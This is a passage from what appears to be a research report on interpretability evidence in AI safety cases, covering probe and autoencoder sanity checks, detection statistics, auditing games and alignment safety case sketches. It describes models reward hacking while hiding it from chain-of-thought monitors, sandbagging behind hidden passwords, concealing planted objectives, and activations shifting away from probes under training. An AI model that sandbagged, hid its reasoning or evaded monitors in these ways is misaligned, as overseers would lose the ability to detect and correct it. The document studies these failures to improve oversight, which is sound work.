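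A probe's developers are probably not the best people to list its weaknesses. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and proposes a process in which developers look for ways a system may not be safe. Evidence can also go out of date after release. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* therefore proposes operational claim points, which connect the argument made at design time to a separate argument about the system in operation. A developer could use one to link a probe's false-alarm rate in testing to its rate in the first month of use.

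### What happens if the tool is wrong

How much evidence an interpretability method needs depends on what the developer does with its results. Safety engineers apply this principle to compilers, test programs and other tools. Under ISO 26262, they consider whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the car or let one go unnoticed. If it could do neither, they need no further evidence about the tool. Otherwise, they judge how likely they are to notice the tool's error by other means, and they need more confidence in the tool when this is less likely. They may have to qualify the tool, for example by running it on cases with known answers or by assessing how its makers developed it.

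For the most critical software, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires fairly light scrutiny of a tool that can miss errors but cannot introduce them. It requires closer scrutiny if the applicant relies on the tool's results to skip some other check.

If an engineer uses a heat map to decide which stop-sign photographs to edit and test next, and the map is wrong, the engineer wastes some time but the safety case still rests on the test scores. But if a frontier developer scans a model for a hidden objective, finds nothing and releases the model with fewer restrictions, an error in the scan could contribute directly to an accident. The developer would also be unlikely to notice the error, because the scan is meant to find what ordinary tests miss. The logic of ISO 26262 would require the highest level of confidence in such a scan, but interpretability researchers have mostly developed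 their tools for exploration.

ISO's August 2024 draft of PAS 8800 extends this practice to AI. It has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, and an informative annex with example assurance claim points for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. However, developers may have to requalify a probe after every model update, whereas a qualified compiler can build many different programs.

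### How methods have failed

A simple way to test a method is to break the model and see whether the result changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the saliency maps. Some kinds of map changed a great deal, but others, including guided backpropagation, barely changed even though the network could no longer classify anything. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture, and people had taken the outline of a bird as a sign that the network relied on the bird.

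A developer who puts a heat map in a safety case should therefore repeat this test on the same network. For a probe, the equivalent test is to train it on activations from a copy of the model with random weights. If the new probe detects "nerve agent" almost as well as the original, the probe is probably responding to the words in the prompt, and its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heat map can depend on the weights and still rank the factors wrongly.

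Sparse autoencoders have failed a similar test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four leading types of autoencoder to recover the features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. The features the autoencoders found were almost all among the most common.

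This bias towards common features matters for safety because the features that worry developers most, such as one for deceiving an overseer, may be active very rarely. The reconstruction score also did not reveal how few features an autoencoder had recovered. In a simpler version where all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another, with a respectable-looking score of about 67%, recovered three out of 3,200. Developers can check whether an autoencoder misses rare features by adding a few of their own to real activations and counting how many it recovers.

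Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed an important part at random values, or kept it close to them. On four standard measures, the partly random versions did almost as well:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
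| How well an AI model could interpret the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is weakened somewhat because one version of the partly random autoencoder could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally unrelated. Even so, the results undermine a common kind of evidence. A developer can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts by reporting that people can label its features. The safety case should include the same score for a partly random autoencoder and rely only on the difference. Because autoencoders are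 also sensitive to their random starting values, the developer should train several and check that the important features reappear.

A simpler method may also work as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with probes built directly on activations, including cases with little data, mislabelled examples or a change in the type of text. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods did not consistently improve the results. A developer who has labelled examples of a hazard should therefore train an ordinary probe as a baseline. Autoencoders are still useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to label, which another method can then test.

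Explanations can also persuade people without being faithful. Researchers often measure an explanation's fidelity by how many of the model's decisions it reproduces. Ward and Habli warn that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead users, because they may not capture causes and several different explanations can fit equally well. Suppose a lending model uses ethnicity, and postcode closely tracks ethnicity in the data. An explanation based on postcode alone could reproduce nearly every decision while omitting ethnicity, the factor a regulator cares about. To find out which explanation is right, the developer has to test the model on applicants whose ethnicity is unusual for their postcode.

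The same concern applies to tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences. The language model that writes the description may guess what a model would plausibly be thinking. Engineers can test for this by giving it activations from the wrong prompt, or scrambled ones, and checking whether the description changes accordingly. They can also ask people to use the descriptions to predict how the model will respond to an altered prompt. Descriptions that do not improve those predictions are weak evidence, however convincing they sound.

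### Measuring detection with planted flaws

None of these checks gives a detection rate. Researchers measure one with planted-behaviour tests, in which one team trains known flaws into copies of a model and another team searches for the flaws without knowing which copies have them. Some researchers call the altered copies model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes "Model Organism Trials" in its discussion of whether deception or related problems could distort its findings.

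The sample-size calculation for a probe's false alarms also works for detection. To be 95% confident that a tool detects at least 95% of flaws, the developer needs 59 independent trials with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With one miss, the number rises to 93, and with two, to 124. A perfect score on only a few trials is weak evidence. If a tool finds three flaws out of three, the developer can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is above about 37%. Ten out of ten raises that figure to 74%.

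The trials also have to be independent. If engineers plant one flaw and run the tool on 59 prompts, they learn only how well it detects that flaw. Sixty altered models may be little better if they contain ten variations on each of six flaws and the tool always finds or misses all ten variations of a flaw together. The developer then has six independent trials, which support a detection rate of only about 61%.

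The team searching for flaws also needs models without a planted flaw, because a tool that always raises an alarm would flag every model that has one. These models should get a similar amount of extra training on harmless material. Otherwise the tool might only detect that somebody has altered the model.

A tool that finds every planted flaw may still miss natural ones, because the two can differ. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a more concentrated trace than months of varied training would. They choose flaws they can imagine and make them strong enough to confirm that the planting worked, whereas a natural flaw might appear in one conversation in a million. A natural flaw may also have survived the developer's usual safety training, so it may be unusually hard to detect. But planted flaws can also be harder to find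 than natural ones, since researchers can train the model so that a particular tool misses them.

Researchers can narrow the gap by creating conditions in which a model develops a flaw it wasn't directly trained to have. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows earlier work of this kind at Anthropic. In the Anthropic work, language models learned to exploit faults in the scoring of coding tasks, known as reward hacking, and then misbehaved in unrelated situations, which nobody had trained them to do. Models like these seem better test cases for a detection tool than a model trained to recite a secret goal, although researchers still chose the tasks and knew what to look for.

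A safety case can at least show how much its argument depends on natural flaws resembling planted ones. Suppose a tool detects 95% of planted flaws, but the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that natural flaws resemble them. If they don't, the developer guesses that the tool would detect 30% of natural flaws. The expected detection rate for natural flaws is then 62.5%, and the rest of the argument should use that figure. The 30% is a guess, but stating it lets an assessor propose a different one.

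### What a clean result is worth

The detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the probability of a flaw before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability of a flaw is

*P*(flaw | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw and a test for it wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, 855 sound models pass. If the test detects 80% of the flawed models, 20 of them also pass, so 2.3% of the models that pass are flawed. If it detects only 30%, 70 flawed models pass and the share is 7.6%, not much below the original 10%.

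An alarm is more informative than the absence of one. With 80% detection, the test flags 80 flawed models and 45 sound ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 64%. An alarm from even the weak test raises it to 40%. A developer can therefore have good reason to investigate when a tool finds something, even if finding nothing would provide little reassurance.

The starting figure of 10% is a matter of judgement, and a critic may prefer 50%. A clean result from the better test would then still leave a 17% probability of a flaw. Developers can avoid part of this argument by reporting the factor (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), by which a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw. This factor is 0.21 for the better test and 0.74 for the weaker one, regardless of the starting figure.

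A second test helps only if it can find flaws that the first one missed. The table again assumes a 10% starting probability. It also assumes that, where the second test can give a different result, its false alarms are independent of the first test's.

| Clean results | Share of flaws that every test misses | Remaining probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One test with 30% detection | 70% | 7.6% |
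| One test with 80% detection | 20% | 2.3% |
| Two tests with 80% detection, fully dependent | 20% | 2.3% |
| Two tests with 80% detection, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 10% | 1.2% |
| Two tests with 80% detection, independent | 4% | 0.5% |

If a developer knows only that each of two tests misses 20% of flaws, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. A GSN diagram does not show where in that range the share falls, because two solutions under one goal look the same whether they are independent or nearly identical. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) includes this kind of dependence among the matters that GSN leaves informal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers safety arguments for robots and other AI systems with bodies, also warns against pooling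 evidence without considering common-cause failure.

Two probes on the same layer are likely to give highly dependent results, especially if engineers trained them on the same examples. If the model detects that it is being tested and its activations change as a result, both probes could miss a flaw for the same reason. Combining a probe with a search of the training data, or with attacks by an outside team, would probably give more independent results. The developer can measure how much two methods' failures overlap by running both on the same planted flaws and counting how many both miss.

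All of these figures are best cases because they assume that the rest of the argument is sound. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* gives an example from pedestrian detection. The first version of its argument had two premises, that the training data represent the road and that an enlarged detection box always covers the labelled area. Translating the argument into formal logic showed that the conclusion did not follow even if both premises were certain, because neither stated that the labelled area covers the whole pedestrian. The paper concludes that a confidence figure calculated by combining evidence is only an upper bound. A scan for hidden objectives can have a similar missing premise if the developer measured its detection rate on one definition of "hidden objective" and the safety claim uses a broader one.

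### Training against the measure

A tool can pass every check and then lose its value because the developer uses it in training. Suppose the developer lowers a model's reward whenever a detector flags unwanted behaviour. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour, or by keeping it and changing whatever the detector reads. Both changes earn the same reward, so training may well favour the easier one.

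Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

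Anyone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving, when its behaviour was getting worse. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. A safety case that still used the earlier detection rate would have overstated the protection the monitor gave.

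Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The company cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reached a similar conclusion in *CoT Monitoring*. They found that a language model reading another model's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the actions and outputs. But when they trained heavily against this monitor, the monitored model learned to hide its intentions and continued to hack.

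The same problem can affect internal evidence. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe responds, training may move the information about deception to a direction the probe does not read. Training could do this very efficiently if the developer directly calculates how each weight affects the probe's score and adjusts the weights to lower it.

Developers can also make a measure unreliable without including it in the reward. Suppose a model has a flaw that a scan detects 80% of the time, and the developer retrains the model and scans it again after each detection. If retraining never removes the flaw and each scan has an independent 20% chance of missing it, the probability of at least one clean result in five scans is 67%. Reporting only the last scan would be misleading, so a safety case should list every scan and what the developer changed after each one.

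A better protection is to keep one detection method out of training and out of any choice between versions of the model, and to use it only once, on the final version. Even that method may be affected if it relies on activations similar to those the developer trained against. The developer should therefore put models with planted flaws through the same training against the other detectors, then measure the reserved method's detection rate on the resulting models.

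## Arguing that a frontier model has no hidden harmful objective

A developer would most want such a reserved method to support the claim that a model has no hidden harmful objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls the full argument for this claim an alignment safety case. The developer has to show that the model will not autonomously pursue a course of action that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, the developer must either make this kind of argument or show that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them.

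Behavioural tests may do little to show that a model has no hidden harmful objective. Suppose a model aims to plant a flaw in its developer's security software and can recognise when it is being tested. Its best strategy is to answer every test question as a safe model would. If safe and deceptive models are equally likely to pass, passing is no evidence of safety, however many tests the developer runs. People turn to interpretability because two models that would act differently in the future must differ somewhere in their weights. But that difference may not appear in the activations that investigators record, because a harmful aim could stay dormant until some later event triggers it.

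Engineers who assess road-vehicle components face no close equivalent to a hidden objective. The nearest is probably the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the instructions in the code. A frontier model could acquire a hidden objective during training without anybody intending it, and no reviewer could find it by reading the weights.

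Average behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a model has a hidden harmful objective, because a model could behave well in 999,999 conversations and commit sabotage in the next. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* cites a 2021 distinction by the researcher Paul Christiano between low-stakes and high-stakes alignment. In low-stakes alignment, a few bad actions cannot cause egregious harm, so average behaviour is what matters. High-stakes alignment also covers rare worst-case actions.

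### Detecting misaligned aims or removing them

AISI published its three arrangements only as rough outlines, so the trees here are one way of filling them in. The two that use interpretability only for detection have most of their structure in common:

- Goal: The model has no misaligned aims that could lead to severe harm.
  - Goal: A search of the model's internals finds no such aims.
    - Solution: results of the search on the final version.
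  - Goal: The search would have found such aims if they existed.
    - Strategy in the first outline: argue from attempts to defeat the search.
      - Assumption: natural misalignment is no harder to detect than the red team's.
      - Solution: a red team trained misaligned models and could not get them past the search.
    - Strategy in the second outline: argue from other evidence of accuracy.
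      - Assumption: this evidence covers the kinds of aim that could cause severe harm.
      - Solution: for example, agreement with independent methods.

A failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers were skilled and had a strong incentive to succeed. The second outline depends less on the attackers' skill, but its assumption is just as hard to defend. A tool could correctly predict a model's behaviour in thousands of ordinary situations and still miss an objective that rarely affects behaviour in those situations.

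The third outline uses interpretability to remove the misalignment:

- Goal: After treatment, the model has no misaligned aims that could lead to severe harm.
  - Goal: Investigators located every such aim.
    - Solution: results of the search before treatment.
  - Goal: Their changes removed these aims.
    - Assumption: no aim survives in a form that the tests cannot detect.
    - Solution: tests of the treated model's behaviour and internals.

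*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a small success with the second goal. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two open models, using small sets of added weights. One was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and another was to argue for Ptolemy's ancient account of planetary motion. They trained an autoencoder on transcripts for each objective and looked for features that were more active in these than in harmless transcripts. Suppressing these features reduced the average rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt did not work, even at four times the strength.

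But the researchers already had transcripts showing the behaviour each objective produced. A developer looking for a hidden objective has no such transcripts, so the experiment is weak evidence that investigators could find every hidden objective. Suppression also leaves the objective in the weights, so the behaviour returns when anyone runs the model without the suppression.

### Watching for features of harmful intent

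Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog carried a more detailed proposal, in which Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, considers models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. One sketch limits the damage a malign model could do, and another examines whether training rewards deception. The interpretability sketch runs roughly as follows:

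- Goal: The model cannot sabotage the company or undermine oversight without triggering a monitor and a detailed review.
  - Assumption: the model cannot alter its own activations to avoid the monitor.
  - Goal: Investigators know which features are active when the model intends serious harm.
    - Solution: features that become active when researchers instruct or push the model to misbehave.
  - Goal: These features are almost never active in use.
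    - Solution: monitoring records.
  - Goal: The model does not behave well only because it believes it is under test.
    - Solution: experiments that strengthen or weaken the features for that belief.
  - Goal: The method catches misaligned models.
    - Solution: games in which a red team trains models to evade it.

The top goal depends on a strong premise, that the model cannot commit sabotage unless at least one known feature is active. Researchers could support this premise by suppressing a feature in deliberately misaligned models and showing that the sabotage stops. That would show that those models needed the feature, but another model might commit sabotage through features that nobody has identified. If the monitor caught 80% of attempts in time to prevent harm, the risk would fall to a fifth, which is a worthwhile reduction but would not justify the word "cannot" in the safety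 case.

A further difficulty, raised by Goldowsky-Dill in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, is that autoencoders may not learn the most worrying features. Under the sketch's rules, the company withdraws a model if these features are active more than a handful of times in use, so they must be very rare in ordinary data. Autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in their training data. Researchers could look for the features in an earlier version of the model, or in transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, but would then have to show that the same features work in the released model. A reply on the sketch's behalf agrees that this is an open problem and suggests rules that combine features, such as an alarm when the harmful intent feature is active and the "this is a fictional character" feature is not.

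Grosse considers it implausible that a model could learn to control its own activations without training that rewards it for doing so, but accepts that a real safety case would need to justify this. One reader proposed an easy test, which is to ask models to write a guide to San Francisco while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and see whether larger models do better. The sketch concludes that none of the three proposals fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

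Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, test a narrower hypothesis, that the model behaves well only while it thinks misbehaviour is unsafe. Their argument might look like this:

- Goal: The model is not merely pretending to share its developers' aims.
  - Goal: Investigators have found the internal variable for the model's belief that it can safely misbehave.
    - Solution: experiments showing that the variable tracks this belief.
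  - Goal: The model still behaves well when they increase this variable.
    - Solution: results of steering experiments.
  - Assumption: the model has no other unintended reasoning that the method missed.

Bad behaviour after the change would be strong grounds for suspicion. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the investigators may have changed the wrong variable or only part of the right one. Clymer and colleagues rate interpretability arguments as weak to moderate in practicality and moderate in maximum strength. They rate arguments based on reasoning that a model has to write out as "strong" in maximum strength, because developers can demonstrate a margin of safety. That comparison now looks too favourable to written reasoning, given how much Google's accidental penalty reduced what a model disclosed.

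### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers test how well investigators do in practice with auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model for the investigators to find. The best-known target is a misaligned model that Marks and colleagues built for a game in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the model works.

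The target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, learned from invented documents that University of Oxford researchers had found 52 biases shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and conceal this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, so users could notice the chocolate in a recipe without knowing why it was there.

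*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective. This is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so the game covers only one planted flaw. Autoencoders were also just one of several techniques the teams used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Investigators who can search that data may find the invented study in it. A developer could not rely on such a search if a harmful objective arose without any document describing it.

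The 2026 experiment therefore tested whether AI agents could find the objective without the data. Some agents had a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately.

In a typical successful run, an agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the target's activations and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with this tool could identify the root cause without any training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any arrangement. Their features revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the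 idea that connected them.

The test conditions still favoured the tool. Earlier work had located the relevant feature just before the middle of the target's layers, so the researchers trained the tool there. A tool trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models. The researchers also built the tool from a copy of the target, which had already learned about the invented study. This is legitimate, because a developer could do the same, but the tool's weights therefore contained the answer before its training began.

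The descriptions can also be wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore trust themes that recur over several tokens more than details, and use other methods to check their conclusions. An agent can check a description by questioning the target, but a safety case that cited only the descriptions would lack that check.

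### When some of the models are harmless

All the teams in the game by Marks and colleagues were looking for an objective that existed, but a developer examining a new model does not know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, included harmless models for this reason. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits to confuse the blue team.

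The sandbagging models did better when the prompt contained a hidden password, which proved that they had the ability. Without the password, Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer of 11 with the password but answered 8 without it. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, where the "password" was a change in the indentation of the list of tools.

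The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
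| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model, which probably encouraged the team to exaggerate. But the errors were serious. After the first phase, the team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

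Most of the team's difficulty came from transcripts and prompts, because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a model that really was weaker, while the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. The deception probes did better on Cedar, giving it high scores across many tasks, which no other model matched. However, the team had no convincing argument that the probes measured deception, so it did not rely on them, and the best evidence available made little difference to the decision.

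The blue team's caution was reasonable, because the probes also responded to the double negatives that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak. A probe of Oak's final layer failed altogether, which the blue team discovered when it told Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise. The blue team also wrongly became more suspicious of Maple because it compared the scores with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The red team caused these problems without training any model directly against a probe, which the rules prohibited.

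Training on a single correct answer worked best. It raised Cedar's scores enough to expose its sandbagging. The blue team did not have time to try it on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. However, Baobab, which was harmless, also gained 10 points on a science test, so a large improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

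Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tasks they want to measure. This lends some support to AISI's third outline, although the removal did not use interpretability. The training works because the developer can choose the task and supply a correct answer. Training on other tasks did not help against selective sandbagging. To remove a harmful objective in the same way, a developer would need demonstrations for the situations in which the model would act on it, and may not know what those situations are.

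### Internal tools against clever questions

AuditBench compares internal and behavioural methods on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and cheating on coding tests. For each behaviour, they trained two copies on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. One copy in each pair then received milder training against confessing, and the other received stronger training. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

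The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which did not use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The next best were two other behavioural tools with similar help. One had the target write the user's next message and scored 53.2%. The other had the target continue an answer that somebody else had begun and scored 51.6%.

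Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had milder training against confessing. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. One tool, which pushed the target's activations towards honesty, did harm overall because the target confessed to faults it did not have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

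Results for particular behaviours were more mixed. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts on an easy version of a model biased against AI regulation. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Two behavioural tools reached 15. But no internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when the target model wrote the user's messages.

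Some failures came from the investigating agent. One model cheated by writing code to fit particular tests. Autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than the best models available in late 2026, so a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains.

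AuditBench's success rates measure how often the agent identified a planted behaviour, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how often it would accuse a sound model. AuditBench cannot provide one because every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew there was one to find. The results on the hardest models are worrying for either kind of method. For models trained on conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

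How researchers plant a behaviour can affect whether it is found as much as the choice of tool does. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

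The success rate was only 10.8% for models made with the most realistic method, which added the quirk during the original training on human preferences rather than in a separate round at the end. The internal methods also generally worked best when investigators could compare a model with a version from before the quirk was added. A frontier developer has earlier versions of its own model, but cannot assume that they lack an objective that arose naturally.

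These models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous. The results still weaken the assumption behind AISI's first outline, because the planted behaviours became harder to find as training became more realistic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains in auditing games transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. Until someone shows that they do, a developer should treat detection rates from ordinary planted-behaviour tests as optimistic.

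### Could interpretability become a dependable test?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could provide evidence that a model has no hidden harmful objective. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* summarises his forecast as an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, with a warning that AI might advance faster. A deceptive model can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but falsifying the processes that produce its behaviour seems much harder, because the model needs them to plan and carry out the deception. An investigator who could read those processes would not have to guess which prompt would make the model reveal its deception.

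The experiments offer some support. Cedar's activations revealed what its misleading answers had hidden from a skilled team. In the Haiku 3.5 experiment, written descriptions of activations showed the reasons for the model's behaviour, which were not apparent from the behaviour alone. Interpretability tools could also improve quickly now that AI systems do a growing share of research. Perhaps thousands of capable agents could examine features that people would never have time to read.

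Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but argued against it in 2025. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests are unreliable but objects that people have held interpretability to a lower standard. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them make errors, so even a model that was not trying to hide anything would be hard to read with confidence. More generally, Nanda doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

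Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one method among several. They could also have another model check a model's reasoning for suspicious intent, edit that reasoning so the model treats "this is not a test" as its own conclusion, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability is a valuable addition because its errors may differ from those of the other methods. Nanda thinks this combination could do a lot of good for early transformative systems even if it isn't highly reliable.

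On present evidence, Nanda is right about reliability. Suppose a reliable test must catch 99.9% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident that a test meets that standard, a developer would need it to detect about 3,000 independent planted objectives without a miss. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, and its agent missed many of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise describes interpretability as "very far" from providing the confidence that a safety case based on understanding would require.

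Amodei's forecast concerns tools that do not exist yet, so it could still come true. But the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both given lower priority to a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which makes it harder for a developer to plan a release around the tools he forecasts. For now, both positions give developers a reason to run internal tests, but neither would justify releasing a dangerous model merely because today's tests had found nothing.

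### Finding a flaw and showing that there is none

One confirmed result can show that a model has a harmful objective, even if the method that led to it is unreliable. When autoencoder features suggested that an AuditBench model was concerned with AI regulation, the auditing agent questioned the model until the bias appeared. If the features had been misleading, the agent would have lost a little time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that finding a concept may be enough for detection, so investigators may not have to understand the whole algorithm that uses it.

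To show that no harmful objective exists, a developer has to cover every part of the model where one could be represented and every situation that could activate it. The Haiku 3.5 experiment shows how easily a search can fall short. Of the two natural language autoencoders used on the model, only the one near the middle revealed the idea behind the model's behaviour. An investigator who had examined only the later layer would have found several odd preferences and could have concluded that they had no common cause.

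The most ambitious response is enumerative safety, which means listing everything a model represents and showing that nothing on the list could lead it to cause serious harm, even in unfamiliar situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as exciting but probably unachievable with current techniques. Even a complete list of features would not be enough, because honest models also represent deception. The developer would still have to show how the model's features combine to produce its actions.

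Lie-detection techniques also have to work on future models, which may represent deception differently and may be better at hiding it. AISI's *Interpretability* lists as an open problem how to argue that techniques developed on current models will still work on future ones.

A second approach is to argue from how the developer trained the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses theory about training techniques, rather than test results, as its central evidence. If the theory showed that a training process would not produce certain harmful aims, the developer would not have to search for every form those aims could take. The developer could then use interpretability to test whether training had worked as the theory predicted, and one clear contradiction would be enough to reopen the argument.

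Without such a theory or much better coverage, a developer whose search finds no harmful objective can still support a narrower claim. The safety case could state that a named team searched this version of the model for a certain number of hours and found none. It should also report how many planted objectives the same team found with the same tools, how the developer planted them, and how often the team reported a harmful objective in a model that had none.

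## Interpretability evidence in developers' deployment decisions

Developers release new models every few weeks, although nobody has shown that any frontier model lacks hidden harmful objectives. Their published reasons for release show how much they rely on interpretability evidence. Anthropic publishes the most detail, including a system card of test results for each major model. Since October 2025 it has also published risk reports, which use those results and other evidence to argue for an overall level of risk, much as a safety case does. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

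### What Anthropic found inside its models

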